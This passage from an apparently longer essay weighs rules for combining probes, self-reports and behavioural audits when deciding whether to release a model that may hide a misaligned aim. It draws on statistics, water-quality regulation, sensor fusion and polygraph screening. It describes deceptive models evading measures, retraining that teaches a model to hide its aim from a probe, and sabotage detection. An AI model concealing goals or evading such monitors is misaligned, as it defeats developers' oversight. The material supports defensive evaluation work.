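These rates assume independent errors. At the other extreme, the errors overlap as much as possible. Among sound models, the 2% that fail the self-report also trigger the probe, and the 3% that trigger the probe also fail the audit. Among misaligned models, the 20% that fail the self-report also fail the audit, and the 30% that fail the audit also trigger the probe.

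| Rule | Detection rate, independent | False-alarm rate, independent | Detection rate, full overlap | False-alarm rate, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 94% | 9.7% | 90% | 5% |
| Two of three | 40% | 0.3% | 30% | 3% |
| All three | 5% | 0.003% | 20% | 2% |

When the measures' errors overlap, the any-alarm rule wrongly flags fewer models, because several false alarms fall on the same model. But agreement among the measures becomes much less convincing. Three alarms have a likelihood ratio of 1,800 if the errors are independent and only 10 if they fully overlap, which lowers the chance of a misaligned aim from 95% to 9%. The errors could overlap if all three measures reacted to the same harmless cause, such as a role that the model's instructions told it to play. Running the measures on different conversations would make this less likely.

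A developer who doesn't know how the errors overlap can still work out a range for the any-alarm rule's false-alarm rate. It is at least 5%, the highest single rate, and at most 10%, the sum of the three. The all-agree rule's rate could be anything from zero to 2%.

An any-alarm rule can't catch a misaligned model that evades every measure. If one misaligned model in ten can do this, the rule can't detect more than 90% of misaligned models, however many measures the developer adds. The rule gains most from measures that miss different models. The probe and the self-report score that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested are a promising pair because they missed different lies.

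### One strong signal or several faint ones

Statisticians have used p-values to study a graded version of this choice for almost a century. Here, a measure's p-value is the probability that a sound model would get a result at least as suspicious as the one observed, so a small p-value is a bad sign.

Tippett's method, from 1931, uses only the smallest of the *n* p-values. The combined p-value is

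1 − (1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ)ⁿ

which is the false-alarm rate of an any-alarm rule whose threshold for every measure is *p*ₘᵢₙ. Fisher's method, from about the same time, uses all of them. It adds up their natural logarithms, multiplies the total by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, which is the distribution this total would have if the model were sound and the measures independent.

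Suppose the probe gives a p-value of 0.002 and the other two measures give 0.5 and 0.6. Tippett's method gives a combined p-value of 1 − 0.998³, or 0.006. Fisher's method gives 0.022. Its statistic is −2 times the sum of the logarithms, −7.42, which is 14.8, and a chi-squared variable with six degrees of freedom exceeds that with probability 0.022. If all three p-values are 0.05, Fisher's method gives the smaller combined p-value, 0.006, while Tippett's gives 0.14, which most researchers would ignore.

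| Method | What it uses | 0.002, 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tippett | Smallest p-value | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| Fisher | Sum of logarithms | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| Stouffer | Sum of z-scores | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Edgington | Sum of p-values | 0.22 | 0.0006 |

Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, before adding. Edgington's method is the closest of the four to plain averaging, and the alarm in the first case barely affects its result. Fisher's method, which isn't really an average, still gives a low figure for the lone alarm because it is more sensitive to the smallest p-value, as is Tippett's (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017, *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*).

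Wilkinson's method, which uses the *r*-th smallest p-value, is a counterpart of the *k*-of-*n* rules. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) identifies Tippett's method as the case where *r* is 1, and relates it to the two-trials rule in drug regulation. That rule is the reverse of Tippett's method, because it requires both trials to show that a drug works rather than just one. A single failed trial therefore blocks approval, much as a single alarm blocks the verdict "safe". But a successful trial is good evidence that a drug works, whereas the clean audit in the worked case is only weak evidence that the model is sound.

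### Which method detects more

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy start from Birnbaum's 1954 proof that any method of combining p-values is the best possible against some alternative, provided that lowering a p-value never weakens the combined evidence of a problem. So no method is best in general, and the choice depends on what the p-values would look like if something were wrong. They work out when each method is best using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that flagging the results with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate.

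To see how much this matters, suppose a developer has three independent measures, each with scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and sets every method to flag 5% of sound models. In one scenario, a misaligned aim raises the average score on one measure by 3, but the developer doesn't know which one. In the other, it raises the average score on all three by 1.5.

| Method | Detection rate if one measure shifts by 3 | Detection rate if all three shift by 1.5 |
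|---|---|---|
| Tippett | 82% | 61% |
| Fisher | About 76% | About 80% |
| Stouffer | 53% | 83% |

A rule based on the extreme value is more powerful when a model's concealment would fail on only one measure, while adding up the evidence is more powerful when a misaligned aim leaves faint traces on every measure. Fisher's method is a good compromise because it comes close to the best figure in both columns. According to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), Birnbaum found that Fisher's method had "somewhat more uniform sensitivity" to the alternatives of interest for most of the problems he considered.

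If the developer already knows which measure will be affected, testing that measure alone is better than using any of these methods. In the first scenario, it would detect 91%. Tippett's method detects less, partly because it is used without knowing which measure will be informative.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are skeptical of Tippett's method. They prove that it is optimal when one p-value is surprisingly small and the others are random except that they must all be larger. Because this condition makes the tests depend on each other in an odd way, they call the method "very difficult to justify in practice" and leave it out of their table of recommendations. But their objection is about the conditions under which Tippett's method is exactly optimal, and a method can beat its common rivals without being optimal. In the first scenario above, the measures are independent and Tippett's method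 still does best of the three.

Their simulations show how badly it can fail. In one, the sign of trouble was smaller test results than there should have been, which leads to too few large p-values rather than a few tiny ones. Pearson's method, which is most sensitive to the largest p-value, clearly performed best. Fisher's method did poorly, and Tippett's could hardly distinguish the two hypotheses even when the researchers combined many tests.

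### "One out, all out" in European waters

Environmental regulators in the European Union have used a weakest-link rule on a large scale. The Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, requires member states to rate the ecological status of their lakes, rivers and coastal waters as high, good, moderate, poor or bad. Biologists rate several elements separately, including algae, larger plants, invertebrates and fish. In *How we assess water quality* (2022), Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency explains that the element with the lowest status at each step determines the result, a principle called "one out, all out".

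Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, point out that the directive doesn't say how to combine the biological elements. The rule comes from official guidance of 2005. Any water rated below "good" needs expensive restoration, so a false alarm can waste public money. A missed problem can leave an ecosystem unprotected.

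Moe and colleagues compared the "one out, all out" rule with averaging on ten Polish lakes, using five biological elements. They first converted the elements to a common scale, because otherwise the lowest score might only reflect the harshest scale. Under "one out, all out", all ten lakes were rated moderate or worse. Averaging raised the class of nine lakes, two of them to "good".

Averaging can hide poor results, as it did for the lake Dąbrowa Mała. The fish and the algae on the lake bed were rated high, the larger plants moderate, and the floating algae and invertebrates poor. The "one out, all out" rule gave the lake a rating of poor, while averaging gave it moderate. When the researchers gave less weight to the invertebrates, the element they trusted least, the rating rose to good, even though the floating algae were still poor.

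The study simulated 10,000 repeat surveys of each lake to estimate how often sampling error would change a rating. The total error rate did not differ significantly between the rules, but "one out, all out" produced more ratings that were too harsh, and plain averaging produced more that were too favorable. Extra sampling error significantly increased the rating errors under "one out, all out" but not under averaging.

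The study's averages and sampling errors imply that repeat surveys would change the class of some lakes much more often than others. At the lowest level of sampling error, "one out, all out" would put Dąbrowa Wielka in a worse class in about 50% of repeat surveys, because two of its elements are not far above a boundary. Averaging would do so in about 6%. For Zarybinek, averaging would put the lake in a better class in about 80% of repeat surveys, while "one out, all out" would change its class in about 10%.

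These figures measure each rule's consistency rather than its accuracy, because the study treats the class a rule gives to the original data as the correct one for that rule. A rule that always overlooked a dying fish population would have a perfect score. The results therefore can't show which rule is better at finding lakes that are really in trouble, and the researchers don't recommend one.

### Precaution and its alternatives

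The official defense of the rule is precaution. It holds that damage to one part of an ecosystem means something is wrong with the whole, and that regulators should protect the most sensitive part. Moe and colleagues add that different organisms can respond to different pressures, such as excess nutrients or habitat loss, so good results for fish are no reason to dismiss bad results for plants.

The same consideration favors Tippett's method, and British regulators used it explicitly. Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, reports on a meeting where they compared "one out, all out" with Stouffer's method. The proposal was to pool elements that respond to the same pressure and apply "one out, all out" across different pressures. For one Welsh lake, Llyn Helyg, confidence that the lake was in good or better condition was 20%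 under "one out, all out" and 99.5% with pooling.

The meeting chose "one out, all out" for all cases, reasoning that no two elements respond to exactly the same pressures. One participant argued that phosphorus pollution would probably show up in one or more of four elements, depending on the lake, in which case averaging would dilute the evidence. An AI developer could likewise check whether two measures respond to the same pressures. Two probes trained to detect the same kind of lie are good candidates for pooling, while a probe for deception and an audit for sabotage are closer to measuring separate pressures.

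Some evidence suggests that this distinction matters in practice. *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) found that "one out, all out" gave acceptable results when the elements responded to different pressures and their uncertainty was not high. Adding elements was especially problematic when they all responded to the same pressure.

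A weakest-link rule can also be too lenient. In one of Ellis's examples, two elements each give only 20% confidence that a site is moderate or better. The regulators would give a site the benefit of the doubt unless they were 95% confident that it had failed, so neither element fails it alone, and "one out, all out" rates it moderate. Multiplying the two figures gives 4%, which would put the site in a lower class. Ellis notes that taking the lower figure has no formal statistical justification, but the meeting preferred it because it was simple and consistent. A weakest-link rule would likewise pass an AI system if three measures were all slightly suspicious but none reached its threshold.

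Critics of the rule have proposed using the median, an average weighted by reliability, or a decision tree. The 2005 guidance itself allows regulators to leave out an element with very uncertain results. Moe and colleagues warn that the omitted element may be the most vulnerable one, and that regulators may eventually stop monitoring it. They also point out that people can choose weights to get the result they want. They suggest reporting a borderline lake as, for example, 60% poor and 40% moderate. This is more informative than a single class, but someone still has to decide whether to restore the lake.

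### An incentive not to look

Under an any-alarm rule, a new measure can change the verdict from "safe" to "withheld" but never the reverse. A developer who wants to release a model therefore has a reason not to build new measures, especially experimental ones, which tend to be noisy. Suppose the developer in the worked case adds a useless measure that raises an alarm on 10% of models, whether sound or misaligned. The false-alarm rate rises from 9.7% to 18.7%, while the detection rate rises only from 94.4% to 95.0%.

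Water regulators have a similar problem, because a country that tests for fewer pollutants has fewer chances to find one above its limit. *How bad is bad water?*, from the Polish water-industry site Wodne Sprawy, describes a proposal to rate chemical status only when regulators have measured every required substance. This would leave more waters unrated, but it would make the ratings comparable and remove the reward for skipping a test. The equivalent for AI would be to apply the same fixed set of measures to every model before giving it any verdict.

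The usual statistical fix is to make each threshold stricter as the number of measures grows, so that adding a measure doesn't raise the overall false-alarm rate. To keep that rate at 5% with *n* independent measures, each measure must have a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/*n*), which is 1.7% for three measures and 0.26% for twenty.

The corrected rule misses more misaligned models. If the probe's scores follow bell curves with equal spread for sound and misaligned models, a probe that detects 90% of misaligned models at a 3% false-alarm rate detects 85% at 1.7% and 64% at 0.26%. Ellis quotes a similar objection from Tony Warn, a policy manager at the Environment Agency in England, who asked what would stop regulators from "adding in lots of pristine clean quality elements" to weaken the test on the one bad element. A developer could do the same by adding seventeen harmless checks to the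 original three. So the corrected rule rewards adding useless measures, as averaging does, while the plain any-alarm rule discourages adding any new measures.

Unequal thresholds reduce the damage. If the audit and self-report scores also follow bell curves, the three measures in the worked case together detect about 90% of misaligned models when each has a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, for an overall rate of 5%. They detect about 93% at the same overall rate if the probe is allowed 4% and the other two 0.5% each. The developer can also give a new measure its own small false-alarm allowance without tightening the probe's threshold. This raises the overall false-alarm rate slightly, but prevents anyone from weakening the probe by adding checks.

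Ellis suggests a simpler solution: choose two or three elements carefully, leave their thresholds unchanged and accept an overall false-alarm rate of 10% to 15% for borderline sites. This approach seems sensible for AI measures with known error rates. Measures without known error rates could stay outside the veto while researchers study how often they raise alarms on sound models, so that developers have no reason to avoid building such measures.

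All of these remedies depend on choosing the measures, thresholds and rule before seeing the results. The regulators called this "Cake's Law", after the saying about having your cake and eating it. Their example was an official who applies "one out, all out" and then, if no element fails, pools the evidence to see whether the combined result fails. This gives the site two chances to fail and raises the false-alarm rate. An AI developer under pressure to release a model is more likely to switch in the other direction, by averaging the results after a veto has blocked the release. Some of the misaligned models that the any-alarm rule had caught would then be released, so the detection rate would fall below 94%.

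## Costs, thresholds and the choice to investigate

A developer who fixes a rule before testing still has to decide how strict to make it, and that choice depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. C_F is the cost of a false alarm, in which the developer withholds a sound model. C_M is the cost of a miss, in which the developer releases a misaligned one.

### The action threshold

If the probability of a misaligned aim is *p*, releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × C_M, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

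*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. In the worked case, the Bayesian 15% and the linear pool's 8.3% exceed it, so a developer who trusted either figure would withhold the model, while one who trusted the geometric pool's 2.6% would release it.

The choice of formula affects the decision only when a miss is between about 5.5 and 38 times as bad as a false alarm. With the Bayesian figure, withholding is better once the ratio exceeds about 5.5. The threshold is 11 with the linear figure and 38 with the geometric figure.

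Doctors use the same threshold when deciding whether to treat a patient without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Both are differences between two outcomes for the same patient. C_M and C_F are also differences, so neither includes damage that a misaligned model would do even while the developer withheld it.

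Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the formula can count the same thing twice when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose only one misaligned model in ten would cause a disaster if released. C_M is then about a tenth of the cost of the disaster. If the developer instead defines "misaligned" as "would cause a disaster", C_M is the full cost, but the prior has to be ten times smaller. Using the full cost with the original prior makes the danger look ten times as large as it is.

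People's intuitive thresholds can differ greatly from calculated ones. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) describe a study in which 28 health workers in Rwanda put their threshold for treating tuberculosis at 52.5%, while calculations gave 2.7% to 11.9%. A threshold of 52.5% implies that leaving tuberculosis untreated is slightly less harmful than treating a healthy person, which is hard to believe. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow. A developer who would withhold a model only if it was "probably" misaligned is likewise treating the release of a misaligned model as no worse than the withholding of an aligned one.

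The threshold should also vary with the situation. Clinicians in South Africa judged hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. They would treat a stable hospital patient if the probability of tuberculosis was at least about 80%, and an unstable one if it was at least 3.4%. For an AI model, the threshold is higher in a sealed test environment than in a product with access to customers' accounts.

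### When one alarm should decide

In 1986 Chair and Varshney worked out the best way to combine yes-or-no decisions from several sensors, such as radars, when the sensors err independently. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, describe the result as a weighted sum that the system compares with a threshold. An alarm adds log(*d*/*f*) to the sum, and a clean result adds log((1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)), which is negative for any useful measure. These are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. The developer should act if the total exceeds

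log(C_F/C_M) + log((1 − π)/π)

where π is the prior. With a 1% prior and a cost ratio of 20, this is log(99/20), or 1.60 in natural logarithms.

| Measure | Added by an alarm | Added by a clean result | Total if only this measure raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral audit | 1.79 | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Self-report | 2.30 | −0.20 | −0.27 |
| Probe | 3.40 | −2.27 | 2.89 |

The probe's alarm takes the total past 1.60 despite the two clean results. A lone alarm from the audit or the self-report leaves the total well below 1.60, mainly because the probe's clean result lowers it so much. If the audit and the self-report both raise alarms and the probe is clean, the total is 1.82, just above the threshold.

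The Chair–Varshney rule is Bayes' theorem combined with the action threshold, so it gives the same answer as comparing 15% with 4.8%. Its advantage is that the developer can work out in advance which combinations of results should block a release. The next table shows these combinations for a range of cost ratios, keeping the 1% prior.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best rule for withholding the model |
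|---|---|
| 0.7 to 5.5 | The probe and at least one other measure raise alarms |
| 5.5 to 16 | The probe raises an alarm |
| 16 to 130 | The probe raises an alarm, or both of the others do |
| 130 to 196 | The probe or the self-report raises an alarm |
| 196 to 1,600 | Any measure raises an alarm |
| Above 1,600 | Withhold the model even if every result is clean |

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, only the probe should therefore have a veto. Giving every measure a veto is best only when that ratio is between about 196 and 1,600. Some developers may think releasing a dangerous model would be that bad, but they should notice that these ratios are close to the range where no set of results from these three measures could justify a release.

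The two-of-three rule doesn't appear in the table because it treats all alarms as equally strong. Viswanathan and Varshney note that counting alarms is the best rule when all sensors have the same error rates. They also cite a proof that the any-alarm and all-agree rules are not the best choices with many sensors.

New results on sabotage offer some support for giving a probe a veto. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at a threshold with 1% false alarms, the best probe for each AI agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than an outside monitoring model did. It also flagged more than the agent did when monitoring itself or answering questions about its conduct. But every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, so a veto that suits one model may not suit another.

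Reducing each score to "alarm" or "clean" also loses information. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) considers four independent sensors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Acting on two or more alarms gives a detection rate of 99.95% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Combining the sensors' raw readings instead can raise the detection rate to 99.98% and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. An AI developer usually has the raw scores, and so can give more weight to a probe score far above the threshold than to one that barely crosses it.

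The rule has two practical weaknesses. First, it assumes that the measures' errors are independent. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends it to correlated measures, but the developer must then know how strongly their errors correlate, both in pairs and in larger groups. Second, the weights depend on error rates, which *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes are not readily available. That paper proposes estimating each sensor's error rates by treating the combined decision as correct. This would be dangerous with deceptive models. If a model fooled the audit and the self-report, and the combined decision was "safe", the system would record the probe's correct alarm as an error and give the probe less weight next time.

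### Testing before deciding

The developer can investigate further before deciding whether to release the model. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, replaced the single threshold with two for cases where another test is available. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold and treat without further testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold. If the probability is between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

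For an AI model, let *d* and *f* be the detection and false-alarm rates of the follow-up test, and let *t* be its cost, including the cost of any delay. Testing has an expected cost of

*t* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × C_F + *p* × (1 − *d*) × C_M

The three terms are the cost of the test, the cost of withholding sound models that fail it, and the cost of releasing misaligned models that pass it. Setting this equal to the cost of releasing the model gives the lower threshold:

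(*t* + *f* × C_F) / (*f* × C_F + *d* × C_M)

Setting it equal to the cost of withholding the model gives the upper one:

((1 − *f*) × C_F − *t*) / ((1 − *f*) × C_F + (1 − *d*) × C_M)

Suppose the follow-up test detects 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Suppose also that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and running the test is 0.05 times as bad as one. The lower threshold is then 0.15/16.1, or about 0.9%, and the upper is 0.85/4.9, or about 17%. The probability of misalignment in the worked case is 15%, which falls between the two thresholds, so the developer should investigate.

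A positive result multiplies the odds of a misaligned aim by 0.80/0.10, or 8, and raises its probability to 59%. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, and lowers the probability to 4%. The action threshold is 4.8%, so the developer should withhold the model after a positive result and release it after a negative one. But 4% is only just below the threshold and is still about four times the original prior.

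The gain from testing is modest. Of 100,000 models, 3,269 show the pattern in the worked case, and 504 of those are misaligned. The next table compares the policies for these 3,269 models, using the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

| Policy | Sound models withheld | Misaligned models released | Cost of testing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release all | 0 | 504 | 0 | 10,100 |
| Withhold all | 2,765 | 0 | 0 | 2,770 |
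| Test once and follow the result | 276 | 101 | 163 | 2,460 |
| Release only after two clean follow-up tests | 525 | 20 | 293 | 1,220 |

Testing once costs about 11% less than withholding every model. This advantage disappears if the test detects fewer than 77% of misaligned models, or if it costs more than about 14% as much as a false alarm. It also disappears if a miss costs more than 23 times as much as a false alarm, because a negative result then leaves too much risk.

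The last row assumes that the developer has a second follow-up test with the same error rates, and that the two tests err independently. After one clean result, the probability is 4%, which is well inside the range where testing is worthwhile. A second clean result lowers it to 0.9%, while an alarm raises it to 24%. This policy costs less than half as much as withholding every model, so a developer who can design two independent follow-up tests has a much stronger reason to investigate than one with only one.

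A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. In a National Academies example, a patient has a 98% chance of disease after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, so many doctors would consider the test pointless for diagnosis. A follow-up test that detected only half of misaligned models, with a 10% false alarm rate, would have the same problem in the worked case. A clean result would leave the probability of misalignment at 9%, so the developer should still withhold the model, and the test would be useless for this decision even if it were free.

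### What makes a second test informative

The follow-up test's usual error rates may not apply to models that have already triggered the probe and passed the other measures, so the developer needs its error rates among those models. A second probe trained on the same data would probably make many of the same mistakes. Suppose it fires on 95% of the misaligned models that the first probe correctly flagged and on 80% of the sound models that the first probe wrongly flagged. A second alarm would then raise the probability of misalignment from 15% to only 18%, and more than four in five investigations would produce a second alarm.

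A follow-up test is better if its weaknesses differ from those of the first test. If the probe may have reacted to role-play, the developer could search the training data for examples that would teach the suspected aim. If the probe may have reacted to the topic of hidden goals, the developer could look for signs of the aim in the model's work without mentioning goals to it.

The test should also be expected to give different results for a hidden aim and a harmless trigger. Suppose a probe fires when a model acting as a company's spokesperson denies favoring that company's products. If the role causes the alarm, the alarm should stop when the developer removes the role and appear when a trusted model plays it. If the model has a hidden aim, the alarm should persist without the role whenever the model denies favoring the company. The developer can also check whether the model recommends the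 company's products more often than comparable ones.

Asking the model again whether it has hidden goals is much less useful, because both a sound model and a deceptive one would answer no. In the example, 80% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones would show the pattern expected from a hidden aim. Researchers could estimate these shares by running the whole investigation on models with planted goals and on models they trust.

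An alarm makes the next test easier to design because the developer knows where to look. Lie detection in people is similar. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), theory and limited evidence suggest that polygraph tests are more accurate when examiners can ask about specific events. Examiners can also test for knowledge that only a guilty person would have, such as the layout of a terrorist training camp. Likewise, an auditor who knows that the probe fired on questions about cloud computing can ask about particular companies and customers.

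### Polygraph screening for spies

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, wrote its report after Congress required polygraph screening of many employees at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The problem resembled the lone alarm in the worked case because spies were very rare, the test measured bodily responses that can have innocent causes, and most people who failed it would not be spies.

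The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90 (on the same scale as AUROC), which it considered better than the polygraph could achieve in practice.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict with employees, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 200 |
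| Lenient, to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 20 |

The committee called the figure in the last column the false positive index. Acting on an alarm breaks even when missing a spy is that many times as bad as punishing a loyal employee. Punishing everyone who fails at the first threshold would therefore be worthwhile only if missing a spy were more than 200 times as bad. The equivalent figure for the lone alarm in the worked case is 5.5.

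The false positive index depends much more on how common spies are than on how accurate the test is. The committee found the index about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when half are. The National Academies' appendix *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing* shows that lowering the accuracy index from 0.90 to 0.70 raises the false positive index only about sixfold, if the test still catches half of the guilty. The same polygraph can therefore be useful with criminal suspects but nearly useless for screening. At an accuracy index of 0.80 and a detection rate of 50%, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty if half the suspects are, but only a 0.4% chance if one in 1,000 is.

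The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening. It said that agencies that used it anyway should treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation. In medicine, a cheap screening test often leads to a more accurate follow-up, such as a biopsy after a mammogram, but the committee knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. It also found no serious research on combining several screening methods, and no written standard for using polygraph results in personnel decisions. When it asked for the Department of Energy's manual on the subject, officials first said that it was restricted and later that they hadn't finished writing it.

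The committee was equally concerned about people who passed. Officials in several agencies believed that passing "cleared" an employee, but a pass provided little information. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed even if he had taken three tests during his 15 years of spying. Passing results could therefore make the agencies less safe if they led officials to relax other precautions.

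Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed later research on the main polygraph technique and judged that these conclusions still stood. The Department of Energy narrowed its polygraph program in 2006–2007 from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

AI developers have some advantages over the agencies. They can copy a model, change one detail of a conversation and run it again thousands of times. They also have far fewer cases to investigate. A developer who trained ten models a year like the one in the worked case would see an alarm from the probe about once every two or three years, and could investigate each alarm thoroughly. An agency that tests thousands of employees may have to investigate hundreds of people to find one spy.

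### How investigations fail

A developer can most easily get a reassuring answer by repeating a test until the model passes. Suppose the developer runs the follow-up test up to three times and stops at the first clean result. If the runs err independently, 49% of misaligned models would pass, along with nearly all sound ones. A model that passed this way would still have an 8% chance of being misaligned, which is above the action threshold. If it passed only on the third attempt, the chance would be 72%, but a developer who reported only the clean result would claim 4%.

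More testing can be legitimate, as the policy of requiring two clean results shows. Even after an alarm, it can be sensible to keep testing if independent tests require few resources. But the developer has to count every result and decide in advance how much evidence will be enough to stop testing.

Second opinions can also make a method look more reliable than it is. The National Research Council pointed out that polygraph examiners who see a colleague's verdict are likely to agree with it. This probably also makes the final decision less accurate. If several people are to judge whether an alarm was false, each should reach a conclusion before seeing the others'.

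Investigators can also explain an alarm away. The activity a probe measures is so complex that someone can nearly always think of a harmless reason for a high score. Suppose investigators find a plausible innocent explanation for 95% of sound models and 80% of misaligned ones. Finding one lowers the probability of misalignment in the worked case from 15% to only 13%. An explanation becomes good evidence when it leads to a successful prediction that would probably have failed if the model had a hidden aim.

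A high clearance rate doesn't prove that investigators are dismissing real alarms, because most of the alarms may be false. The National Research Council understood that follow-up investigations at the Department of Energy almost always cleared employees who hadn't confessed. But with 200 false alarms for every spy caught, even a perfect investigation would clear 99.5% of the people who failed. In the worked case, the follow-up test should clear only about 79% of models. If a developer's investigations cleared nearly every model, the prior could be too high or the investigations too weak. The developer could find out by including some models with planted goals, without telling the investigators which ones.

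An investigation without a deadline can be as harmful as a wrong verdict. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years, and badly damaged morale. AI developers face the opposite danger if they release or keep using a model during the investigation, because a misaligned model could do damage before it ends. In the worked case, testing once is only slightly better than withholding the model, and the advantage would disappear if even 4% of the damage from a misaligned model happened before the test was finished. The developer should therefore restrict the model during the investigation and set a date for a decision. If the evidence hasn't changed by then, the probability of misalignment is still 15%, so the model should remain restricted.

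How long to wait before acting on an alarm depends on whether false accusations or delays do more harm. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) studies a system that plants decoys on a company's network and watches for employees who interact with them. Among the designs it compares, acting on the first interaction wrongly accuses at least 63% of honest employees during the monitoring period, while waiting for the second lowers that minimum to 28%. Waiting for a second or third interaction did less overall harm in all nine combinations of conditions when false accusations did serious harm, but acting on the first did the least in six of the nine when delay was the more harmful problem. This supports temporarily restricting an AI model at the first alarm, since a temporary restriction does much less harm than a permanent one.

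Retraining the model until the alarm stops is a tempting mistake, because retraining may remove the aim but may also teach the model to hide it from the probe. Suppose retraining removes the aim from half of the misaligned models, hides it in the other half and stops the probe's alarm in every case. The probability of a misaligned aim would fall only from 15% to 7.7%, even though all three measures would now be clean.

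*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies a more careful way to use a lie detector during training. Low-cost reviewers, who usually prefer deceptive answers, judge most of the model's responses, and the detector sends suspicious ones to a more discerning and expensive reviewer. The researchers measure how often the model gives a deceptive answer that the detector misses. Counting alarms wouldn't be enough, because they can become rarer either when a model becomes more honest or when its lies become harder to detect. Another version of the method gives flagged answers a negative reward, including truthful answers flagged by mistake. Training against a probe in this way could therefore distort the behavior of a sound model too.

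A developer who retrains a model should keep at least one good measure out of the retraining and use it only at the end. If the follow-up test stayed out of the retraining and its error rates did not change, a clean result would lower the 7.7% to 1.8%. The developer should also keep a copy of the original model so investigators can still find out what caused the alarm.

### When nobody knows the costs or the prior

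All these calculations use a prior and a cost ratio that nobody can measure. The National Research Council had the same difficulty with polygraph screening and advised against using a formal cost-benefit analysis to decide on it. The evidence for many of the numbers was weak, and the committee saw no scientific way to compare effects as different as a laboratory's morale and the chance of catching a spy. It preferred to describe the likely consequences of each policy and let officials debate the value judgments.

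This is a strong objection to treating 4.8% as an exact limit, but a weaker one to the method, because a developer can try a wide range of assumptions and see which decisions stay the same. The next table gives the response to the probe's lone alarm with the lowest expected loss for three priors, using the original single follow-up test. The last three columns show how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm.

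| Prior | Probability after the alarm | Release | Investigate | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | Below 10 | 10 to 235 | Above 235 |
| 1% | 15% | Below 1.1 | 1.1 to 23 | Above 23 |
| 10% | 67% | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.9 | Above 1.9 |

If a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, releasing the model without further checks is never the best choice in this table. The choice between investigating and withholding depends much more on the prior. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the developer should investigate with a prior of 0.1% or 1% and withhold with a prior of 10%. A developer would normally restrict the model during an investigation anyway, so people who disagree about the prior can often agree on what to do first.

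They may not need to settle the prior and the cost ratio separately either, because the choice between releasing and withholding depends only on the prior odds multiplied by the cost ratio. Someone who assumes a 1% prior and a ratio of 20 will make the same choice as someone with a 0.1% prior and a ratio of about 200.

The prior and the costs determine how concerning a result must be before the developer should act, but they don't affect which results are more concerning. With the error rates in the worked case, a lone alarm from the probe is more concerning than alarms from both the self-report and the audit, which are more concerning than an alarm from only one of those two. So no choice of prior or costs can make the two-of-three rule the best one for these measures.

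The conclusions are less secure if the probe's error rates are wrong. If its false-alarm rate is 20% instead of 3%, investigating is still the best choice with a 1% prior when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With a 0.1% prior, the developer should release the model unless a miss is at least 69 times as bad as a false alarm. If misaligned models always pass the audit and the self-report, the probability of misalignment after the alarm is 25%, and withholding the model becomes better than running one follow-up test. With two independent follow-up tests, investigating would again be the better choice. A developer should therefore measure the probe's false-alarm rate on trusted models and prepare a second follow-up test before arguing about the prior. Both steps could change the decision, and the developer can take them without knowing how common misaligned models are.

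## How developers have handled measures that disagree

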